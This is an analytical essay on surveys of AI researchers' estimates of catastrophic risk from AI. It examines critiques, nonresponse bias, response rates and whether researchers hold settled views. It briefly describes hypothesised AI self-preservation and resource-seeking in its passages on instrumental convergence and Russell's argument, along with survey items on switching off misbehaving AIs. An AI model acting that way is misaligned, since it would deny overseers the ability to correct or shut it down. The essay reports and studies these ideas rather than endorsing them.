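Some people invited to take ESPAI have argued publicly that its questions exaggerate the field's concern. Scientific American reported their objections in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* after the 2023 results came out.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He liked some of them but thought many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that told respondents to assume HLMI will eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result from questions like these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funding for research that would assess each risk and benefit properly.

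Dietterich's point about HLMI applies to ESPAI's five-outcome question but not to the three explicit questions about extinction or disempowerment, where the medians were no lower. Not every result would have been alarming, since respondents could type zero and a median of zero would have made a reassuring headline. But he is right that it takes little to alarm people, because even a 1 percent chance of extinction sounds frightening.

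Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism, and that it was unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do or when it would exist. He called such vague notions dangerous because they distract from more urgent problems.

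When a question doesn't specify a mechanism, two people who both answer 5 percent may be thinking of entirely different events, such as an engineered virus and a gradual loss of political control. The loss-of-control question names a broad cause, but respondents still have to imagine how it would lead to disaster. This makes the answers hard to use for deciding what to prevent. It matters less for the narrower claim that researchers decline to rule out a catastrophe, because a person can reasonably hold that belief without knowing how one would happen. Van Erven's regret also shows that taking part in ESPAI doesn't mean a researcher endorses its questions or considers the subject worthwhile, since his answers are presumably among the 2,778.

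Scientific American also printed Grace's reply. She argued that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask, though "not necessarily" to the exclusion of everything else. She said the different worries about AI don't compete because they "all add together as an emphasis to be careful". In AI Impacts' FAQ, she responds to the accusation that the survey plants the idea of extinction by noting that half of respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Her organisation also tested the questions by having people say aloud what they thought each one meant. These precautions may prevent misunderstandings, but they don't address the objection that respondents might never have raised extinction themselves.

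Grace and Dietterich both think the numbers are rough estimates, and both want more dedicated study of the risks. They disagree about whether it is useful to collect researchers' guesses before anyone has done that work.

Other critics question who runs and pays for ESPAI. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both connected with effective altruism. That movement aims to do the most good possible and has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uncomfortable with this focus. Grace responded that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to the claim that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think. In the FAQ she adds that funding for this kind of work has been easy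 to find, so there is little incentive to please any particular funder.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers who publish there would probably have been more concerned than average about present harms such as discrimination. But both conferences are much smaller than the venues ESPAI included, so adding them would probably not have moved the median much.

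### A lower figure from 2019

Before the UCL survey, the best evidence for low concern came from a questionnaire much like ESPAI's. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of machine learning researchers begun in late 2019. The team wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and 524 responded. They also contacted the 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, and 84 responded. A technical error left questions out of some of the questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version in March 2020.

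Across both groups, 373 people divided their probability among the five outcomes that ESPAI uses. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2 percent. The other medians were 20 percent for extremely good, 27 for on balance good, 16 for more or less neutral and 10 for on balance bad.

The 2 percent is hard to compare with ESPAI's 5 percent because the surveys defined the machines differently. ESPAI's HLMI has to beat human workers at every task. Researchers from the 2018 conferences were asked about machines that can collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. A researcher could consistently consider these less capable machines less likely to cause extinction, so the lower median might come from the definition rather than from less concern among the researchers.

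Zhang and colleagues kept ESPAI's definition for the people they recontacted. They combined the two groups after finding no significant difference in the expected value of their answers, an average score that counts "on balance good" as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. This check is inconclusive because two groups can have the same average score while giving different probabilities to the worst outcome, and because at most 84 people answered with the older definition, too few to reliably detect a small difference.

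The gap between 2 and 5 percent also need not reflect a large shift in opinion. The 2023 ESPAI median would have fallen below 5 percent too if another 9 percent of respondents had given the worst outcome less than a 5 percent chance.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is part of Effective Altruism Funds, but their 2019 survey produced a lower median than any of the three ESPAI waves. Funding from these sources therefore doesn't by itself lead to an alarming result.

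### Weaknesses in the UCL evidence

The UCL survey is larger than any published ESPAI wave, but its response rate is about half as high. In 2023, 15 percent of the people ESPAI contacted answered at least one question, while 7.6 percent of those UCL contacted started its questionnaire. These two measures are more alike than those in the usual comparison, 15 percent against 4, which exaggerates the difference because UCL's 4 percent includes only the people whose answers the team analysed.

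AI Impacts also describes the UCL team's selection of people as opaque, finds no reported effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and says that the team apparently excluded 20 percent of completed surveys. If so, about 5,300 people finished the questionnaire, and more than 1,000 of them are missing from the results. Removing people who turn out not to be AI researchers would be sensible, but excluding this many could also change the balance of opinion. AI Impacts has an interest in defending its own survey, but O'Donovan and colleagues also assume some self-selection, and write that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

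These problems could have biased the 3 percent figure in either direction, but they would have to be severe to hide a widespread preoccupation with extinction. The people who didn't answer would have to name existential risk as their top worry about three times as often as those who did for it to be as common among everyone invited as malicious use was among respondents.

A more basic limitation is that O'Donovan and colleagues asked only for the greatest worry. A researcher who named something else may still take the risk of extinction seriously. The 3 percent figure can show that few researchers put extinction first, but it can't show that the rest consider it negligible, or what probability they would give it if asked. Karanam's headline, which suggests that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat, therefore goes further than the answers support.

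The answers are also older than the paper's 2026 date suggests. Tech Brew points out that the survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. AI Impacts has now released the long-delayed results of its own 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose title sums up the researchers' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Neither that title nor the newer evidence from *Pacing the Frontier* and Sandle shows how many researchers would now name extinction as their greatest worry.

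## The case that most have no settled opinion, and what happens when they meet the arguments

The two previous cases assume that silent researchers have an opinion about AI catastrophe. Many of them may not have one, because their work has never required it. On this view, their silence doesn't come from contempt or hidden fear, and they make up a probability on the spot when a survey team asks for one.

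If so, arguing about whether an answer of 5 percent is complacent or alarming is a mistake, because these people don't hold it as a belief. Their answers could also change a lot once they had a reason to form a view, so it matters how researchers respond when they first meet the arguments for taking catastrophe seriously.

### How to recognise a made-up answer

The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. His paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin. On the whole, their answers did not drift further apart over four years than over two, which they should have done if people had been changing their minds.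 Converse concluded that on some questions a minority had firm opinions and nearly everyone else answered more or less at random.

The most direct test for non-attitudes is therefore to ask the same people again a few weeks later. Other warning signs are answers that shift when the organisers change something trivial or that cluster on round numbers. None of these is conclusive. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from vague questions rather than vague opinions. His objection also applies to ESPAI's extinction questions, which name no specific mechanism. Someone with firm views could answer differently a month later because they imagined a different catastrophe.

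Nobody appears to have published a retest of this kind on machine learning researchers. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues reached 84 people who had also answered ESPAI in 2016, but people can change their minds for good reasons in three years.

A steady median across surveys is weak evidence that individuals hold steady opinions. If everyone in a large group picked a number at random, and the next group did the same, the two medians would still be close. The same limit applies to the similarity of answers across surveys and question versions, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) treat as robust evidence that most AI researchers saw a real risk.

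The steadiness of the answers is also a little suspicious. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, but the mean answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years barely changed. A researcher who had worked out how the risk depends on the pace of AI might have revised both the date and the risk. However, those two questions set no time limit, and someone could reasonably think the danger is the same whenever HLMI arrives.

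The other signs of unsettled opinion are present but weak. Answers to the extinction questions cluster at 5 and 10 percent, but people with considered views also round their estimates. ESPAI respondents give inconsistent answers to differently worded questions about much the same thing, as people without settled opinions would, but people with firm opinions do this too.

### How much respondents had thought about it

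ESPAI's question about how much people had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines comes close to asking whether they have an opinion. The answer "a lot" came with the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". The table combines the group sizes and medians from Grace and colleagues. The size of the middle group comes from subtraction and is an upper limit because some people may have skipped the question.

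| Prior thought (2023) | Respondents | Share | Median, extinction or disempowerment | Median, "extremely good" | Median, "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very little" or "a little" | 621 | 23% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| "A moderate amount" | up to 970 | up to 36% | – | – | – |
| "A lot" or "a great deal" | 1,113 | 41% | 9% | 15% | 5% |

In the last group, about a quarter (10.3 percent of all respondents) chose "a great deal", and the rest (roughly 31 percent of all respondents) chose "a lot".

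So up to 59 percent of respondents placed themselves below the level that mentions having one's own views. This is probably the best single number supporting the idea that most researchers have no settled opinion, but it is a rough guide. The examples were only illustrations, and someone who occasionally reads about the subject may well have a view. On the other hand, "social impacts" covers much more than catastrophe, so some of the 41 percent may have thought hard about jobs but never about extinction.

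According to AI Impacts, 95 percent of respondents answered one of the explicit extinction questions, although they were free to skip it. Most of the people who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines must therefore have given a probability that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. Converse would have expected this, because people who agree to take a survey usually try to be helpful, and leaving an answer blank seems uncooperative.

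The low-thought group may still have been guessing, even though its median of 5 percent is the same as everyone's. Someone who wants to convey "unlikely, though who knows" has few obvious numbers to choose from, and 5 is one of them. A better check would be to see whether this group's answers are more scattered than other people's, or more concentrated on a few round numbers. Grace and colleagues publish the groups' medians but not the spread, though anyone could make the comparison from the anonymised responses, which are public.

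### What experts know of the arguments

Researchers are unlikely to have a settled opinion about arguments they have never come across. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how many had come across them. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. Most of the people emailed had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and fellows of ERA:AI, the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. These fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample. The answers date from mid-2024 or soon after, since one of the texts Field used came out in June 2024.

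Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. The safety ideas included instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue the same few sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because they help with nearly everything else. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. A third was coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should aim for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

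| Term | Knew at least a little about it | Same, academics only |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 100% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 57% | 74% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |

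According to Field's abstract, 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure includes only those who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16 percent knew a little about it, so at least 37 percent had heard of it.

Researchers can hold an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. More than 40 percent were also unfamiliar with empirical risk minimization and with Markov random fields, both textbook topics in machine learning. Part of the gap in safety vocabulary is therefore an ordinary result of specialization within the field.

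People who knew the safety terms were more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of those who weren't.

Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong, but the correlations are small. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in that belief (0.23² ≈ 0.05). A handful of safety researchers also contribute to the pattern. Their average rating of the off-switch statement is so low that none of them can have agreed with it. If all of them knew the term "scalable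 oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to a little over 20. Safety researchers are rarely silent on catastrophe, so the smaller gap without them is more relevant here.

Field also reports a consensus that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with 78 percent of respondents agreeing (77 in the body of the paper). Yet 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 percent that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. At least 19 percent must therefore have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about.

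A person could hold both views. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists, so a respondent might fear catastrophes from weaker systems. They might also think that concern is part of a researcher's job. But people with no opinion also tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement they are shown. The 78 percent is therefore poor evidence of a worked-out concern, and it comes from a small, non-random sample. Field accepts that people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. The shares given for each type of job also fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 people from industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others), not 111.

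### What happens when researchers meet the arguments

In the 2023 ESPAI data, the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was 9 percent in the high-thought group and 5 percent in the low-thought group. Answers bunch at 5 and 10, so the median can jump even if only a few people answer differently. Across the three explicit questions, about 47 percent of all respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. The share in the high-thought group was at most about half, because a larger share would have raised its median to at least 10.

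The same group also gave a higher median probability to an "extremely good" outcome, 15 percent compared with 10. More thought seems to go with somewhat more extreme expectations in both directions.

Grace and colleagues report that 71 percent of the high-thought group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance, and that 41 percent did so for extremely good outcomes. Neither figure fits the group's medians, but both would if the paper had swapped them by mistake. In that case, 41 percent of the high-thought group and 34 percent of the low-thought group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 percent chance. The swap is a guess, but it also fits the total for all respondents, which the printed figures match only if almost nobody in the middle group gave such an answer.

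The organisers showed about half the respondents an argument from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and textbook author. Russell's argument is roughly that a machine's goals may not match human values, which are hard to pin down, and that a sufficiently capable machine will try to keep itself running and gather resources to do its task. The machine may also, he argues, push anything its goal leaves out to an extreme, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

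AI Impacts reports that of the 1,322 people who judged this argument, 54 percent thought it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. 32 percent thought the problem moderately important, and 14 percent thought it unimportant or not real. But when the organisers asked how valuable it was to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, 31 percent said more valuable, 39 percent equally valuable and 30 percent less valuable. Most researchers, then, accept the argument when they read it but do not conclude that it deserves priority. The summary came with no rebuttal, which made agreeing easy, but the divided answers on priority show that respondents weren't just approving everything the organisers put to them.

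According to Field, Vael Gates held structured interviews with around 100 AI experts in March 2022, presented the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked what they thought. Field later took 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and turned the top nine into the statements in the survey. These included the claims that AGI is too far away, that people can always switch a machine off, and that future AIs will be mere tools.

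Experts who had no opinion beforehand could still produce objections like these within minutes. The off switch is an obvious reply for anyone who has worked with computers, so interviewees could have raised it without having considered the matter before. Its popularity does suggest that even a newly formed opinion may be fairly predictable. Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred material aimed at their own field, which is usually more technical and less philosophical. A researcher unmoved by one text might respond differently to another that makes the same case.

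Field tried to measure the effect of reading directly. The survey software assigned each respondent at random to one of four texts:

- Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, an eminent researcher's summary of the alignment worry.
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an older warning that deals mostly with other technologies.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future.
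- A *Wired* news story about AI misuse that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk, as a baseline.

Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. Field interprets the small changes as a sign that experts hold robust, coherent worldviews, which would count against the idea that they have no settled opinion.

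The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. In a simple comparison, two groups of that size must differ by about 0.85 standard deviations, roughly one point on the five-point scale, to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The result therefore rules out little besides a very large change of opinion, which a reading of under five minutes would rarely produce.

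An hour of argument at Harvard in March 2026 seems to have changed views more, though the audience was not a sample of researchers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote together, covers the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event, only eight of whom were faculty or academic researchers.

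The median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 stayed in the same band. Among the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine moved up and none moved down. Among the 32 who had known a great deal, seven moved up and one moved down. Among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down.

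Newcomers changed their answers most, as one would expect if they held their first answers weakly. But pure guesses should move in both directions on a second try, and all nine newcomers who changed their answers went up. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of that would have been 1 in 512. Something at the event pushed them, perhaps the arguments or perhaps the pressure of answering the same question in a room where a speaker had just spent an hour on the danger. No comparison group heard a different talk, and the second survey came straight after the event, so nobody knows whether the change lasted a month.

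The Harvard results also complicate Field's link between familiarity and concern. Before the event, people who knew the subject well gave no higher estimates than people who did not. Self-selection could explain this, because people who neither knew nor worried much about AI risk probably stayed away. After the event, the people with the least prior exposure tended to give the highest estimates. But the organisers asked about prior exposure only after the event, and an hour with Soares may have changed how much people felt they had known.

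### Why familiarity and concern might go together

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. But in the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 55 percent of the AI researchers asked thought people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research.

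The correlation can't show who is right, because several processes would produce it. The arguments may persuade people who learn them, or people who are already worried may look for the arguments. Sceptics may also find the opening pages silly and stop before they learn the vocabulary that a questionnaire would test. One of Field's respondents dismissed the assigned text as "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and someone with that reaction probably won't read a second one.

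If sceptics tend to stop reading early, that alone could create a strong correlation between familiarity and concern. Suppose 50 concerned researchers and 50 sceptics all open the same introductory article, and 40 of the concerned but only 10 of the sceptics go on to read more. Of the 50 who read more, 80 percent are concerned, compared with 20 percent of the other 50, even though nobody has changed their mind.

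A larger experiment could separate these explanations. Its organisers would invite a random sample of conference authors without mentioning risk, and ask each for a probability of catastrophe. A few weeks later they would randomly assign each person to read the case for taking catastrophe seriously, an equally long case against, or an unrelated article. They would ask everyone for a probability again immediately afterwards and six months later.

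Because texts would be assigned at random, people's earlier concern could not explain a difference between the groups. The organisers would have to count everyone assigned a text, including those who stopped on the first page, or early stopping would distort the result again. Recording where each person stopped would show whether sceptics stop sooner. Another group could choose their own texts, which would show whether worried people seek out worrying material. The people given the unrelated article would also provide Converse's test, because they would answer the same question twice with nothing relevant in between.

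Such an experiment is feasible. Each group would need about 390 people to detect a rise from 47 to 57 percent in the share who see at least a 10 percent risk, and ESPAI had 2,778 respondents in 2023.

Part of the experiment may already have been run. About half of those respondents read Russell's argument, and AI Impacts says it assigned questions at random and asked the explicit extinction question at the end. If the Russell question was also assigned at random, researchers could compare the extinction estimates of people who had just read his argument with those of people who had not, and see whether a short case for concern changes the views of ordinary conference authors. Grace and colleagues do not appear to have reported this comparison, but the public data should allow it.

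## Whether the people who did not answer think differently

ESPAI's 2023 results come from 2,778 people. Another 15,681 people with working email addresses, more than five times as many, never answered a question. Researchers who find AI catastrophe a silly subject may have deleted the emails while their worried colleagues took the survey. If so, most of the nonrespondents are sceptics, and the published probabilities are too high for the field.

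After Grace presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) on an online forum, a commenter called lilly objected that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Lilly had run surveys and was, if anything, inclined to believe the results, but a computer science professor had told lilly that the numbers did not match what friends and colleagues said in conversation. Grace asked why such impressions should be less biased than the survey. Her question is fair, since a professor's friends are not a random sample either, but it doesn't show that the survey is accurate.

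### What the missing answers could change

Suppose a fraction r of the people invited respond, a share R of them give at least some probability, and a share N of the others would have given it too. The share in the whole invited group is then

population share = r × R + (1 − r) × N

In 2023, 2,778 of 18,459 researchers answered the survey, a response rate of 15.05 percent. The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports that 57.8 percent of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance. The corresponding share among researchers who did not answer is unknown.

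From the survey data alone, the share of the population who would give 5 percent or more could be anywhere from about 9 percent (0.1505 × 57.8), if none of the non-respondents would, to about 94 percent, if all of them would. Including the 3,300 or so authors for whom the organisers had no working address widens the range slightly, to between 7 and 95 percent.

The median for the whole invited group drops below 5 percent if fewer than half of the group would give 5 percent or more. That happens when N, the share of non-respondents who would give 5 percent or more, is below 48.6 percent, because (50 − 8.7) ÷ 0.8495 = 48.6. This threshold is only about nine percentage points below the share among respondents.

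The same threshold can be expressed as response rates. If exactly half the invited group would give at least 5 percent, then 17.4 percent of that half responded, compared with 12.7 percent of the other half, making the worried half 1.37 times as likely to respond. The table shows both calculations for several claims about the field.

| Claim about everyone invited in 2023 | Respondents at or above the threshold | Claim fails if non-respondents' share is below | Claim fails if people above the threshold were more likely to respond by a factor of more than |
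|---|---|---|---|
| The median for catastrophe from loss of control is at least 10% | 51.4% | 49.8% | 1.06 |
| The median for "extremely bad" is at least 5% | 57.8% | 48.6% | 1.4 |
| At least a quarter give "extremely bad" 10% or more | 37.8% | 23% | 1.8 |
| The median for extinction or disempowerment (general question) is at least 1% | about 75% | 46% | 3 |
| At least a tenth give "extremely bad" 10% or more | 37.8% | 5% | 5.5 |

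The 10 percent median on the loss-of-control question is very fragile. It would fall if non-respondents were two percentage points less likely than respondents to give an answer that high, and with only 661 answers, chance could move the share who did by about four points. The 5 percent median is fragile too. The claim that the typical researcher gives catastrophe at least a 1 percent chance is much less fragile, although it depends on an estimate of where the bottom quarter of answers lies.

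About 1,020 of the 2,704 people who answered the five-outcome question gave "extremely bad" at least a 10 percent chance. That refutes the idea that nobody in AI worries about catastrophe, whatever the people who did not answer think, but it can't establish what most researchers believe.

The response rate is a poor guide to the size of the nonresponse bias. The commenter lilly pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60 or 65 percent. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26 percent and predicted about 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Their preprint also mentions a survey of life scientists with a rate of 15.7 percent. But a typical rate doesn't make a survey unbiased, since other surveys with low rates may be biased too.

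Rearranging the formula shows what the response rate does:

error in the published share = (1 − r) × (R − N)

At a 15 percent response rate, the published share is off by 85 percent of the gap between respondents and non-respondents. At 60 percent, it would be off by 40 percent of the gap. If there is no gap, there is no error at any response rate. Even with a 60 percent response rate, the median of 5 percent would fall if fewer than 38 percent of non-respondents would have answered 5 percent or more. About 87 percent of the people invited would have had to respond to guarantee a median of at least 5 percent whatever the others think. The UCL survey had a lower response rate, so the same gap would produce a larger error.

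### How large a gap is plausible

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to lilly under Grace's post and asked for a number. Roughly 40 percent of respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Christiano reasoned that if the true share were only 20 percent, worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to respond as the rest. He found a factor of three implausible and would have been surprised even by two, because the invitation described a survey about progress in AI and he saw no obvious way for views about risk to affect response rates so strongly.

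Christiano thought a factor of about 1.5 in either direction was more likely, so the true figure might be 30 or 50 percent instead of 40. He based this factor on the largest demographic differences in response, such as the one between universities and industry, and said he knew of no research that would give a better estimate.

A factor of 1.5 would do little to weaken the claim Christiano was discussing, but it could change the median. If people who gave "extremely bad" at least 5 percent were 1.5 times as likely to respond, they would make up 48 percent of the field instead of 58, and the median would be below 5 percent. With the same bias, the share giving at least 10 percent would fall from 38 to 29 percent, still more than a quarter of the field. If the bias ran the other way, 67 percent of the field would give at least 5 percent.

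The demographic differences may also be the wrong comparison. Someone in industry probably skips a survey because they are busy or because $50 means little to them, and neither reason has much to do with the future of AI. A researcher's opinion about the future of AI is much closer to the survey's subject, so it could have more effect on whether they respond. But as Christiano noted, payment should reduce this kind of selection by bringing in people who don't care about the topic.

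### What people knew when they decided

Grace and colleagues report that 3,270 people opened the 2023 survey, including 492 who left without answering anything. So 15,189 people, or 97 percent of the non-respondents, never saw a question. Some of them, though nobody knows how many, must never have noticed the emails, so their absence has nothing to do with their opinions. The rest could judge the survey only by the emails.

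The invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", so people could not easily have avoided the survey because of its extinction questions. They could still have decided whether to take part based on their interest in AI's future. A researcher who thinks long-range predictions about AI are a waste of time could have declined without suspecting that the survey included questions about extinction, and might well have put the probability at zero if they had answered. By October 2023, two open letters about AI safety had also received wide publicity, so some people may have guessed that a survey about AI's future would cover extinction.

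AI Impacts argues that the emails' links to earlier surveys gave recipients little indication that the survey covered extinction. The abstract of the 2016 paper is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and the page on the 2022 survey mentions extinction only some way down. In the 2024 written comments, only four respondents mentioned one of the organisers, Grace, by her first name, and two of them said they were familiar with her. But anyone who recognised the organisers' names and deleted the email would have left no comment.

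The 492 people who opened the survey and left are easier to assess. AI Impacts says they could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction, so many had probably left before reaching it. It concludes that any bias from this group is small. The bias would be larger in the worst case, where all 492 would have given "extremely bad" less than 5 percent. The share giving at least 5 percent among everyone who opened the survey would then be 49 percent, just low enough to pull the median below 5 percent. But that assumption is extreme, because the median would stay at 5 percent if as few as 30 of the 492 would have given 5 percent or more.

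People who started the survey but dropped out matter even less. AI Impacts considers the worst case for the results, in which the least worried respondents were the 5 percent who dropped out and the 5 percent of the remainder who skipped the explicit extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th percentile on the five-outcome question and the 45th on the explicit ones, which are both still 5 percent. Dropouts and skipped questions therefore can't explain the 2023 medians.

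AI Impacts also reasons that if many researchers had stayed away because they expected questions about extinction, others who didn't expect such questions would have quit when they reached them, and hardly anyone did. This argument has some force, but giving up halfway through a survey is different from ignoring an email. Someone ten minutes in has already spent most of the time the survey takes and can expect $50, so they may put up with a question they find ridiculous. The argument is also clearly weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73 percent of respondents finished, according to Grace and colleagues. They give no reason for the lower completion rate.

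### The experiment with logos

If the organisers' connections to the AI safety community attracted worried researchers, changing the names on the invitation might change the response. AI Impacts reports that Grace tested this in 2022 by sending some invitations with no logo and others with various combinations of logos from the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8 to 9 percent before the later reminders.

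These results make it unlikely that any logo greatly changed the total number of responses. But a logo could still change who responds. Suppose an invitation goes to 1,000 worried researchers and 1,000 sceptics. With no logo, 85 from each group respond. With a safety organisation's logo, 110 of the worried researchers and 60 of the sceptics respond. The response rate is 8.5 percent in both cases, but the share of respondents who are worried rises from 50 to 65 percent. To detect this, Grace would have to compare the answers people gave under each logo, and AI Impacts reports only the response rates.

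Grace also varied the affiliations listed in the invitation, and here the response rates did differ. The rate was especially high when the invitation listed Oxford alone and especially low when it listed Oxford and FHI. Grace reads the overall pattern as noise, and it may be, but this gap is also what we would expect if a link to existential risk put some people off. The test can't distinguish these explanations. She was trying to raise the response rate, not to measure bias, so she sent the survey in tiny batches, changed other parts of the invitation along the way and concentrated on whatever seemed to be working.

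### Who responded less often

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up public information about them. The table shows how often members of four groups responded and what those who responded said.

| Group | Relative response | Views of those who responded | Effect of the shortfall on the published risk figures |
|---|---|---|---|
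| Industry | 61% | Same median risk as universities; median for "extremely good" 12.75%, compared with 10% | Little, though the survey may understate optimism |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad | Slightly too many extreme answers |
| At least 1,000 citations | 69% | 59% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, compared with 58% overall | Almost none |
| People in Asia | 84% | Median for extinction or disempowerment 10%, compared with 5% for North America and Europe | Figures slightly too low |

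The first two ratios compare how common a group was among respondents and among non-respondents. The other two compare a group's response rate with the overall rate. Because the overall response rate was low, the two measures differ little, and a ratio of 61 percent on the first is about 65 percent on the second. The last row gives the views of people who took their first degree in Asia, some of whom may now live elsewhere.

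The lower response from Asia would make the survey understate concern, contrary to what the critics suspect. The lower response from women would make it overstate concern about bad outcomes, but only slightly, because women were only about one in ten of the people sampled. Even if men were 20 percentage points more likely than women to give an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5 percent chance, correcting the balance would lower the overall share who did so by less than one percentage point. The samples contain so few women that their true response rate could be anywhere from about 40 percent of men's to the same as men's.

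Joshua Blake, another commenter under Grace's post, called the survey about as good as one can reasonably expect from a survey of AI researchers, but wanted the organisers to correct for response bias by weighting, which means counting answers from under-represented groups more heavily to give each group its proper share of the total. He expected weighting to make little difference. Pollsters routinely weight surveys of the public to match census figures. Pew Research Center (2025), however, surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States between August and October 2024 and left their answers unweighted, because there is no definitive source on the makeup of that population. ESPAI's organisers are better placed to weight their results, since their population is a list of names and they can look up the people in a random sample of it.

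However, weighting only corrects for traits that someone can look up. It would give industry researchers their correct share of the results, but those who answered would still stand in for those who didn't, which works only if the two groups hold similar opinions. Silent researchers' views on AI catastrophe can't be looked up, because they haven't stated them publicly.

Similarly, the 5 percent median among respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines may not hold for equally uninterested researchers who ignored the survey, since they may have been more dismissive.

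### Why people refused

Dietterich turned down the survey because of its questions, and AI Impacts knows of a few other people who declined for reasons connected with their opinions. In 2024 it gave people who didn't want to take part a link where they could quickly explain why, and only 12 out of tens of thousands did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI progress or long-term risks taking attention away from "systemic problems".

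AI Impacts suggests from this that perhaps 10 percent of non-respondents refused because of their opinions. It thinks even this is too high, and that the effect on the results would be small anyway. The formula also gives a small effect at 10 percent. If a tenth of non-respondents refused for this reason and would all have given "extremely bad" less than 5 percent, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share of the field giving at least 5 percent would fall from 58 to 53 percent and the median would not change.

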